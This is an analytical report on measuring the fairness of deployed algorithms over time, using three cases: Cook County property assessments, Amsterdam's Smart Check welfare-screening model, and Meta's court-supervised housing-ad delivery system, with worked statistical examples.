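The result measures the effect of the reassessment if Chicago's slope would otherwise have changed as the suburban slopes did. Chicago's slope and the suburban slopes had moved roughly in parallel in the year before the reform.

Chicago's slope rose by 0.216 from −0.43, about halfway to zero. The change appeared in the first quarter and lasted for the two years that Liu followed. A $200,000 home's assessment fell by about 19 per cent, or $39,000, relative to that of a $543,000 home. That would save its owner about $660 a year if the whole change came from lowering the cheaper home's assessment. Owners of expensive homes appeal more often and win larger reductions, but the effect was still 0.216 after both stages of appeal.

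The findings on race are less certain. Among homes of equal price, those in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents had lower ratios before the reform, probably because the old regressions valued them using low neighbourhood averages. The reform reduced this difference, raising those homes' relative assessments. But many of them were also cheap, so they benefited from the flatter price slope.

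In the northern suburbs, the slope was only about −0.22 before the county adopted the new model, and it then changed by 0.03 to 0.05, which Liu could not distinguish from zero. The previous reassessment there was already fairly accurate, with an average error of 17.1 per cent, and the new one reduced the error only to 15.9 per cent. In Chicago, the error fell from 40.0 to 28.0 per cent.

In 2017, valuations in the southern suburbs were as regressive as Chicago's, with a slope of −0.46. The 2023 reassessment changed the slope by only 0.007 (standard error 0.033), and its average error was 26.7 per cent, the same as in 2020.

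### How frozen values change fairness

While an assessed value stays fixed, a rise in the home's price lowers its ratio in proportion. If cheap and expensive homes rise in price at different rates, the slope changes too. Here is an invented example with two homes:

| | Cheap home | Expensive home |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed value, fixed | $130,000 | $400,000 |
| Price at reassessment | $100,000 | $400,000 |
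| Ratio at reassessment | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Price two years later | $130,000 | $440,000 |
| Ratio two years later | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The slope between the two homes changes from −0.19 to −0.08. The owner of the cheap home still pays 24.5 per cent of their combined tax, but the fair share, based on market prices, rises from 20 to 22.8 per cent. The bill has become fairer even though neither it nor the model has changed. If the expensive home had gained 30 per cent and the cheap one 10 per cent, the slope would have steepened to −0.28.

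This happened in the southern suburbs, where prices between 2017 and 2022 nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. By 2020, with the 2017 values still in force, the slope had moved from −0.46 to −0.38.

Liu separated this drift from the effect of each reassessment by comparing both the old and the new values with sales from the same year. The slopes in this table do not adjust for the racial makeup of neighbourhoods, so they differ slightly from those above.

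| Reassessment | Old values when new | Old values just before replacement | New values, same sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| South 2020 (earlier models) | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Chicago 2021 | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| North 2022 | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.21 |
| South 2023 | −0.36 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| Chicago 2024 | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| North 2025 | −0.21 | −0.30 | −0.19 |

The northern suburbs provide the clearest case of harmful drift, though Liu says little about it. Their slope worsened from −0.21 to −0.30 between 2022 and 2025, and the 2025 reassessment reversed the change. In the previous cycle the slope had stayed at −0.23 while the average error of the ageing values grew from 17 to about 30 per cent, so a monitor that tracked only accuracy would have shown a large deterioration by 2022 even though fairness had not changed. Fairness measured when the values were new was therefore a good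 guide to later fairness in that cycle, but a poor one between 2022 and 2025.

### Why the new model erred in opposite directions

The county values homes as of 1 January, using sales from earlier years. According to Liu, the new model values homes at roughly the recent price level in their neighbourhood, so it tends to undervalue them if prices then rise and overvalue them if prices fall.

Suppose the county reassesses the two homes above at their current prices of $130,000 and $440,000. If the cheap home then gains another 15 per cent and the expensive one 5 per cent, their ratios become 0.87 and 0.95, which favours the owner of the cheap home. If the cheap home's price stays the same while the expensive one gains 5 per cent, the ratios become 1.00 and 0.95, which favours the other owner, even though the model and its data are the same in both cases.

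The earlier trend continued in Chicago, where prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods rose by 16 per cent in 2021, compared with 6 per cent in the most expensive fifth. As a result, the new values were too low where prices had been rising fastest. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth rose by 24 per cent in 2021 and 19 per cent in 2022, but by only 4 per cent in 2023, when prices in the most expensive fifth rose by 6 per cent. The new values there were highest, relative to sale prices, in the neighbourhoods where prices had been rising fastest.

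A stall explains the direction of this error better than its size. The new values separated the fastest- and slowest-rising southern neighbourhoods by about 4 per cent, more than a gap of two or three points in one year's growth would produce. The northern values of 2022 also leaned towards neighbourhoods with fast past growth, and Liu does not show that prices there had reversed.

Liu also argues that the new model had less to correct in the south because of earlier market changes. This is true of differences between neighbourhoods. The slope across southern neighbourhood averages had gone from −0.23 in 2017 to +0.05 by 2023, while Chicago's was still −0.12 when its reform arrived. But the overall slopes just before the two reassessments were almost identical, at −0.39, and most of the remaining southern slope was among homes in the same neighbourhood. Chicago's reform reduced the slope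 within neighbourhoods from −0.70 to −0.55. The southern reform left it at about −0.73, which earlier price growth between neighbourhoods cannot explain.

### How strong the evidence is

The statistical significance of the Chicago result depends on what counts as an independent observation. Chicago's eight townships all received the new values at once, so they are not eight separate trials. Grouping errors by township gives p < 0.01. Liu prefers a bootstrap that treats the three regions as the units and randomly changes the signs and sizes of their errors to see how often chance produces an effect this large. It gives p = 0.03 with an adjustment for neighbourhood race and 0.08 without. A stricter test repeats the analysis as if each region in turn had received the reform. Chicago shows the largest effect, but with three regions the p-value cannot be lower than one third. The difference between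 the Chicago and southern effects has a p-value below 0.01 by township and 0.11 by region.

The size and suddenness of the change in Chicago are more persuasive than any of these p-values. Liu also checked whether new management alone could have produced it. Kaegi's office had reassessed the north in 2019 and the south in 2020 with earlier models, and the slope changed by no more than about 0.05 in either region. But in 2021 the office also shifted groups of predictions towards recent sale prices to prevent regressivity. The office produced Chicago's 2024 values without that step, and about two thirds of the improvement since 2018 remained. The step was therefore not essential, but its share of the 2021 gain is unknown.

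The county's intermediate predictions are not public, so Liu built substitute models to explain why accuracy did not improve in the south, giving a boosted model and a simpler regression the same archived data. From 2019 to 2022 their average errors were within about one percentage point of each other. In 2023, when the price trend broke, the boosted model's error was 26.6 per cent and the regression's was 25.9. This fits the idea that a flexible model follows recent trends more closely and loses more accuracy when they end. But the difference is small and from a single year, and it disappeared when the models predicted prices on the date of each sale instead of on 1 January.

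*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) examined 26 million sales and assessments from 95 per cent of US counties and also found that more accurate assessments tended to be less regressive. In its simulations, adding property characteristics to a model nearly always improved both accuracy and fairness or neither. However, when Acevedo Villena and colleagues fitted a boosted model and a linear one to the same Cook County sales, the boosted model was more accurate and more regressive. Its average error was $75,655, against $90,092 for the linear model, but its ratios fell by about 9 per cent with each doubling of a home's value, compared with under 2 per cent for the linear model. This does not contradict Liu, because their linear model is not the county's old system, but it suggests that richer data may have improved fairness in Chicago more than the boosted trees did.

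Acevedo Villena and colleagues also tested a remedy that gives extra weight in training to errors on very cheap and very expensive homes. It cut the measured bias by 49 per cent on sales held back for testing and by 39 per cent on sales from 2025, so the first test was a fairly good but somewhat optimistic guide to the later benefit. The office has added a related method to its public code as an option. Kaegi lost the Democratic primary in March 2026 (Quig, 2026, *Cook County assessor favorite Patrick Hynes vows ‘stability,’ detente with appeals board*), so a new assessor will decide whether to use it.

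An outside evaluation by Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago also found much less regressive assessments between 2019 and 2024, according to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi’s Reforms* (2025). The Real Deal's *Kaegi credited with fixes to unfair tax system, but accuracy lags* (2025) stressed the evaluation's finding that many homes remained under-assessed. Berry's evaluation had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the reform's effect from the market's.

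### Timing audits by market movement

Laws that require audits usually schedule them on fixed dates or when the system changes (see the section on legal duties). Liu proposes a trigger based on the market. The county would use its sales records to calculate assessment-to-price ratios for different segments and order a full audit when the ratios diverged. Liu has not tested whether this would work better than a fixed schedule.

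The northern slope worsened by 0.09 over three years without a reassessment. Checking only after a new model would have missed this, which is a strong argument against relying on system changes alone. The case against a fixed schedule is weaker, because these drifts took years and an annual check of the ratios could have found them. A market trigger would save money in quiet periods and respond sooner in fast ones, such as 2021.

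Sampling noise limits either approach. The southern slopes in 2017 and 2020 each had a standard error of about 0.06. If the two estimates are independent, the drift of 0.08 is about one standard error of the difference, and the slope would have to change by about 0.24 for a monitor to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. In the north, where the estimates are more precise, a change of about 0.09 would be enough. Tracking the resale prices of the same homes could give an earlier warning, because price growth in the cheapest and most expensive southern neighbourhoods differed by 15 percentage points in 2021 alone. However, this would miss errors among homes within a neighbourhood, which did not improve in the south.

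An audit also cannot correct a property's assessed value, which stays in force until the next reassessment. Quig and Nitkin (2025), in *Brace For Impact*, report that Chicago's 2024 reassessment doubled the values of 37,000 homes in historically neglected neighbourhoods on the South and West sides, where investors had helped push up prices. By Liu's measure, those owners had been paying too little relative to their homes' market value. Reassessing more often would spread such increases over several years and leave less time for errors in either direction to build up.

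## Amsterdam's welfare application screening model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out welfare applications for closer scrutiny. City staff decided whether each flag was correct, so every fairness figure below depends partly on their judgement. Amsterdam had no independent record to check the flags against, whereas Cook County can check its valuations against sale prices, which buyers and sellers set without the assessor.

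Amsterdam began designing the system in 2019, the same year it emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It tested the model on three sets of data: past investigations, recent applications that it scored without consequences, and live applications in 2023.

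### What the model predicted

A caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. Payments may be delayed during an investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. It was an explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. An enforcement employee then checked whether the flag was justified. If it was, a colleague investigated. A third employee decided on the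 benefit.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by investigative journalists, points out that the people investigated were not typical of beneficiaries. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries overall.

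The model's training label recorded a judgement that an application deserved investigation, which is a much broader category than fraud. The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, put fraud at around 3 per cent of applications. The city admitted that its labelling left room for subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to apply the label to migrants, the model would have learned to do the same, and a test that used the same labels would have counted the resulting flags as correct.

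### Why the city chose the false positive share

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version of the model. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

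The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flags. It reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so no group should carry more of that burden than another. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong because it thought that measure concerned the efficiency of the predictions more than their impact on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate than the false positive rate, because an analyst has to check only the flagged applications, whereas the rate requires knowing how many of the unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong.

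The false positive share has a weakness, which is that it depends on the base rate. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts, but the false positive share was only 1.3 times as high, because the data counted a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants as having done nothing wrong. Prejudiced labels would make the measured gap even smaller, since an innocent person labelled "investigation-worthy" no longer counts as a false positive.

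### The first test and the correction

For its pre-pilot test, the city ran the model on applications made between 26 April 2021 and 28 March 2022. Staff re-investigated the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

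The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. Unlike the model, the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Replacing them with the model would have shifted wrongful flags from some groups to others, and Lighthouse Reports judged the model's bias against vulnerable groups to be greater than the caseworkers' bias.

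The developers then reweighted the training data. Their approach matches a method by Kamiran and Calders, which gives each past case the weight

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 past investigations, 510 of them investigation-worthy:

| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
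| Western, not worthy | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
| Non-Western, not worthy | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Before weighting, 45 per cent of the Western cases and 60 per cent of the non-Western cases are investigation-worthy. After weighting, the share is 51 per cent in both groups, so the model is less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with errors.

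After reweighting, the false positive share was almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city had not tried to correct other gaps. The gap between men and women remained, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong also grew. Lighthouse Reports overstates this last trade-off by calling it mathematically guaranteed. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can't meet every fairness standard exactly, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once.

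In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) explain why reweighting can shift errors in ways its users don't intend. The weights make group and label independent, so they push the model towards equal flag rates, even when the user wants to equalise some type of error. The researchers tested this on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels and base rates of 7 to 14 per cent. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases, but partly by making the model miss more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, which accounted for about three quarters of the apparent gain in fairness. Overall accuracy barely changed, so it did not reveal the extra missed cases.

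Those simulations concern health care, where missing a case does the harm. In welfare screening, flagging harms the applicant, so reweighting would harm the group with the lower base rate, whose members the reweighted model flags more often. Whether this counts as a harm depends on the labels, because if caseworkers had labelled migrants unfairly, reweighting would have corrected some of their error.

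The city had reason to be confident before the pilot because the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, and the city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry now lists the model as out of use but still presents this pre-pilot result as an advantage.

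### The live pilot

In the pilot, the city used Smart Check to score nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch ones. Both gaps had reversed since the first test. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and that its flags were about as likely to be correct as theirs.

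The gap between men and women reversed in the pilot, although the city had not corrected for sex. Reweighting by nationality could have changed this gap indirectly, but it had left the gap in place in tests before the pilot, so reweighting alone is unlikely to explain the pilot results. The new pattern matched the one the city had found among its caseworkers. This could be a coincidence, or something about the applicants or the staff's judgements may have produced the same pattern under both methods.

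Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women. That gap of 2.2 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so it could easily arise by chance. If the shares were 20 and 24.4 per cent, the gap would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam reports that, in the final evaluation from the end of 2023, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives contradicts Lighthouse Reports, which reported that the model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was right equally often, so it must have produced more false positives. The comparison with caseworkers is itself uncertain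 because accounts of the pilot differ. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening, which would leave only earlier figures for comparison, while the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications in parallel.

The sources also give different dates. The city's summary puts the pilot between April and August 2023, the Algorithm Register between April and July, and Lighthouse Reports between June and August. If the analyses covered different months, they may have covered different applications, which could explain some of their other disagreements. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but Lighthouse's technical analysis and the city's summary both give November 2023. The city council endorsed the decision the following April.

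### Which measures move when base rates change

More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, but the share among incoming applications was probably far lower. Asiaee and Aryan's theorem on group-conditional prior shift, introduced earlier, applies here if, within each group, the distribution of inputs for each outcome is the same in the training cases and the incoming applications.

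The proof is short. If innocent members of a group have the same mix of inputs, the model gives them the same mix of scores, and the same share of them exceeds the threshold. The group's false positive rate therefore stays fixed, and by the same argument so does its sensitivity. Any measure that combines people with and without the outcome can change. With p for a group's base rate, s for its sensitivity and f for its false positive rate:

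| Measure | Formula | When p changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | s | fixed |
| False positive rate | f | fixed |
| Flag rate | p × s + (1 − p) × f | moves in a straight line |
| False positive share | (1 − p) × f | moves in a straight line |
| Positive predictive value | p × s / flag rate | moves along a curve |

In simulations by Asiaee and Aryan, the gap in error rates stayed at about 3 percentage points no matter how much base rates changed, while the gap in flag rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

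Amsterdam had therefore chosen a measure that can change even if the model treats each kind of applicant exactly as before. Here is an invented example in which the order of two groups reverses:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, fixed | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Base rate in testing | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| False positive share in testing | 0.150 | 0.175 |
| Base rate in use | 0.07 | 0.07 |
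| False positive share in use | 0.279 | 0.233 |

In testing, group B has the higher false positive share. Group A has the higher false positive rate, but half its members are investigation-worthy and so cannot be false positives. Once nearly everyone in both groups is innocent, the share depends almost entirely on the false positive rate, so group A's share is higher. In general, equal false positive shares stay equal only if the proportion of innocent people changes by the same factor in both groups.

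This is only an illustration. Neither the city nor the journalists established why the real gaps reversed, and a fall to a common base rate would have moved the nationality gap the other way. In the first model's results, the base rates were 60 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent for Dutch ones. Suppose that, at those base rates, the reweighted model wrongly flagged the same share of all applicants in each group. Its false positive rate would then have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If both base rates had fallen to 7 per cent and the false positive rates had not changed, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but in the pilot it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often. For base rates alone to produce that result, at least 24 per cent of non-Dutch applicants would have had to be worth investigating, even if no Dutch applicant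 was.

The theorem's assumption was also doubtful in Amsterdam. The innocent people in the training data had looked suspicious enough for someone to investigate them. Most innocent applicants in the pilot had not been selected this way, so the model's false positive rates could easily have changed, and by different amounts in different groups.

A fall in base rates does help to explain why the model flagged so many people. Asiaee and Aryan give a formula for correcting a calibrated score, which amounts to multiplying its odds by

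(new base rate odds) / (old base rate odds).

Suppose the base rate falls from 50 to 7 per cent. The threshold of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27. Multiplying these by 0.07 / 0.93 gives odds of 0.096, or a probability of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with a true probability above 56 per cent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94. The true base rate is unknown, so this calculation uses the share that caseworkers flagged, 7 per cent, as a stand-in. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have been easy. It found the reversed bias harder to explain.

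### Whether fairness corrections survive in use

Amsterdam is a single case with a small pilot, so it cannot show how often a correction made in development fails later. Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) tested this more broadly in *Is It Still Fair?*. They compared seven algorithms designed for fairness with four ordinary ones under covariate shift, using five datasets and ten fairness measures. In several cases, models that had started out fair became much less fair.

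They also found that neither the size nor the direction of the shift correlated with the size or direction of the resulting unfairness. Tracking how far the inputs have shifted therefore cannot show whether a correction still works or which group now does worse.

Repeating the correction on new data is possible but has drawbacks. Asiaee and Aryan estimated each group's new base rate from unlabelled data, then chose a separate threshold for each group to equalise flag rates. In one simulation, this cut the gap in flag rates from 10.6 percentage points to 2.0, but it reduced accuracy by about 2 points and widened the gap in error rates from 3 points to about 15. Their method also requires knowing each person's group when the model is in use.

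Some corrections may never have worked as well as their developers believed. In Narla's eight evaluations, five results for models with large initial gaps went against the general pattern. Each reversed when Narla set a minimum group size or fitted the thresholds on data separate from the training set.

### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in late November 2023. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and it could not be certain that the model met this condition. Groot Wassink later told the council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not rule out discrimination but wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. His request was reasonable given data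 from only 1,600 applications, although live testing would have exposed more applicants to mistaken investigations.

Critics had objected long before any pilot results existed. In March 2022 the Participation Council called for the project to end, arguing that it infringed citizens' rights and processed too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. The developers responded by removing variables such as age, but the council still opposed the project. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that equal treatment of migrants as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment of subgroups such as migrant women. In November 2023 he recommended stopping the project because the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

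The published data are not detailed enough to test de Zwart's point about migrant women, because they cover characteristics such as sex and Dutch citizenship separately, not in combination. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and returned a confusion matrix for each characteristic. The journalists had to trust these figures, though they saw no sign of manipulation. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its new results for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the main findings were the same. With individual records, analysts could have used the methods described in the section on the health-care cost algorithm to divide the change among possible causes.

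The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It has gone back to having caseworkers screen applications. Its own analysis found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, argued that returning to a biased process was also a decision, and that the objections to Smart Check applied to that process too. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center's article.

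## Housing advertisements on Meta under court supervision

Amsterdam tried to correct its model's bias before the pilot, but a different bias appeared once the model was in use. In 2022, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled a lawsuit by agreeing to measure who was seeing each housing ad in the United States while the ad was still running, adjust its delivery, and meet published targets. These obligations came from the settlement rather than from the general laws covered in the section on legal duties.

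The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing and in advertising for it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, this was the first federal lawsuit over algorithmic bias under that act. It challenged three parts of Meta's system: options for targeting users by protected attributes, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and the algorithms that choose which targeted users actually see an ad. These algorithms can produce bias even when an advertiser targets everyone in a city, because they favour the people they predict will respond.

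Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act, and to stop offering the lookalike tool for housing ads. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to correct how it delivers those ads.

### The eligible and actual audiences

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares two audiences for each ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting choices and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who has seen the ad in question.

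The comparison counts impressions, and an impression is one appearance of an ad on someone's screen. In the eligible audience, each user counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw in those 30 days. Suppose an ad targets 100 men, who saw an average of 300 ads each, and 100 women, who saw 200 each. Men then account for 60 per cent of the eligible impressions, so they should receive 60 per cent of this ad's impressions.

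The measure of the difference is called variance, though it is unrelated to the statistical variance discussed earlier:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

In an example from *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), men and women each have half the eligible impressions, but men receive 40 per cent of the ad's impressions and women 60 per cent. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 per cent, so Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

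For race, the formula uses four groups. Here is an invented example:

| | White | African American | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible share | 60% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Delivered share | 52% | 27% | 13% | 8% |
| Difference | 8 | 12 | 2 | 2 |

The differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is 12 per cent.

The formula gives small groups little protection. If African American users have 4 per cent of an ad's eligible impressions and never see the ad, the variance can be as low as 4 per cent, which meets even the stricter of the settlement's two limits. The baseline also reflects the advertiser's targeting, so an ad aimed at a mostly White area can have a variance of zero while reaching almost nobody who isn't White.

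### How the system adjusts bids

Whenever Meta has space to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. Imana and colleagues give the formula that ranks them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta chooses the bid for each user.

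VRS starts working once an ad that the advertiser has labelled as housing is running. After every set number of impressions, it counts how many went to each group, adds random noise to protect privacy, and calculates the variance. A machine-learning module then raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer. For example, an ad with a $4 bid, an action rate of 2 per cent and a quality score of 0.03 has a total value of 0.11, so it would lose to a rival ad with a total value of 0.12. If VRS multiplies the bid by 1.25, the housing ad's total value rises to 0.13 and it wins, while multiplying the bid by 0.75 lowers the total value to 0.09.

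The module does not receive any individual's race or sex. It uses the latest variance and an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the viewer. The embedding must still be correlated with race and sex, since otherwise changing the bids could not shift the mix of people who see the ad. Meta does not tell advertisers how VRS has changed their bids or costs.

### Coverage against the targets

The settlement left the targets to be negotiated. The Justice Department (2023) set them out in a letter to the court as levels of coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at most 10 per cent, or at most 5 per cent. The targets rose in three stages during 2023.

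The consultancy Guidehouse checked the results every four months. The figures below come from its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and four later reports with the same title, from October 2023, March 2024, June 2024 and October 2024. They cover ads with at least 300 impressions, and targets are in brackets.

| Period | Sex, variance up to 10% | Sex, up to 5% | Estimated race, up to 10% | Estimated race, up to 5% |
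|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to April 2023 | 87.6% (80.6%) | 78.1% (68.5%) | 75.6% (69.7%) | 52.1% (48.5%) |
| May to August 2023 | 93.5% (84.8%) | 86.7% (73.4%) | 80.1% (74.0%) | 57.6% (52.6%) |
| September to December 2023 | 93.8% (90.2%) | 83.8% (78.3%) | 81.3% (80.1%) | 58.8% (56.8%) |
| January to April 2024 | 94.2% (90.2%) | 84.2% (78.3%) | 81.4% (80.1%) | 59.5% (56.8%) |
| May to August 2024 | 93.7% (90.2%) | 86.3% (78.3%) | 83.8% (80.1%) | 64.0% (56.8%) |

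Ads with more than 1,000 impressions had separate, slightly higher targets. Meta met all 40 targets across the five periods, though at one point coverage for race was only 1.2 percentage points above the requirement. Coverage for race rose in every period, including after the targets stopped rising.

The targets allow nearly a fifth of ads to exceed 10 per cent variance by race, and they do not limit by how much. The coverage figures also cannot show how much VRS reduced variance, because they do not include the same ads delivered without it.

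If Meta missed a target, it would have to explain the likely cause and the remedy. After two misses in a row, either side could begin a dispute procedure that might end in court.

The agreement was due to run until 27 June 2026, which left time for five more full reporting periods after August 2024. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists only the first five reports. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's November 2025 copy of the court docket has no entries after January 2023, which suggests that no dispute had reached the judge. It does not show that reporting stopped, because the first five reports are not on the docket either.

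Both records end before June 2026, so they do not show whether the two sides extended the agreement or whether Meta has kept VRS running without it. The department's promise not to sue again over the same allegations lasts only as long as the agreement.

### Estimating race from surname and address

Users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta does not store their race. To measure variance by race, it uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the area where they live. By Bayes' rule,

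P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race).

This assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated. Here is an invented example for a surname whose bearers are 60 per cent White and 30 per cent Black, in an area home to a larger share of the country's Black population than of any other group:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
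|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname | 60% | 30% | 4% | 6% |
| Residents of this area per 100,000 of the group nationally | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 60 | 120 | 4 | 6 |
| Estimated probability | 32% | 63% | 2% | 3% |

Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability exceeds 50 per cent, so it would count this user as Black. If the area had only 2 per 100,000 of the country's Black population, the probabilities for White and Black would both be 46 per cent, so Meta would not assign the user to either group. A higher cutoff makes the assignments more accurate but leaves more people unassigned.

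The cutoff also turns uncertain estimates into definite ones. If 1,000 users each have a 60 per cent chance of being White and a 35 per cent chance of being Black, Meta counts all 1,000 as White, although about 350 are probably Black.

Errors like these can hide real differences. Suppose Black users account for 50 per cent of an ad's eligible impressions but only 34 per cent of its actual ones, and everyone else is White. The true variance is 16 per cent. If the method recognises 70 per cent of Black users and mistakes 10 per cent of White users for Black, the measured Black share is 40 per cent of eligible impressions and 30.4 per cent of actual ones. The measured variance is then 9.6 per cent, so the ad passes the 10 per cent limit. The real error rates are unknown and could differ between the two audiences, but Imana and colleagues also warn that ignoring errors in estimated race can make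 disparities look smaller.

Guidehouse found that variance and coverage were sensitive to the cutoff. It accepted 50 per cent as reasonable because academics, companies and regulators commonly use that figure. This suggests Meta's choice was conventional, but it is little evidence of how accurate the estimates are for Meta's users.

### Privacy noise and small samples

Meta uses differential privacy, adding noise to its counts by race so that it is hard to work out any individual's estimated race from the totals. The noise also changes the measured variance. For its first report, Guidehouse created artificial users and ads, which Meta processed 30 times with noise and Guidehouse processed without it.

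| | With noise, average of 30 runs | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Coverage at the 5% limit | 32.9% | 54.2% |
| Coverage at the 10% limit | 85.3% | 96.0% |

Noise tends to raise the variance because the formula ignores the direction of each difference. Ceross and Zhu found the same bias in fairness audits. Noise had a large effect on coverage because 31 per cent of the artificial ads had a variance within one percentage point of the 5 per cent limit.

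On average, the noise probably makes Meta's results look worse than they are. Results for single ads are much less reliable. One ad's measured variance ranged from 2.9 to 26.3 per cent across the 30 runs, although the underlying impressions were the same. VRS also uses noisy counts to adjust bids, so it will sometimes correct a difference that does not exist.

Guidehouse later found that noise could raise coverage when more ads lie just above a limit than just below it, which was not the case between May and August 2024. Noise could also raise coverage when many ads have few impressions, because Meta does not allow the noisy counts to fall below zero. Guidehouse judged that rule reasonable because it matched the settlement's definitions and common practice, but the rule's effect on coverage remains unclear.

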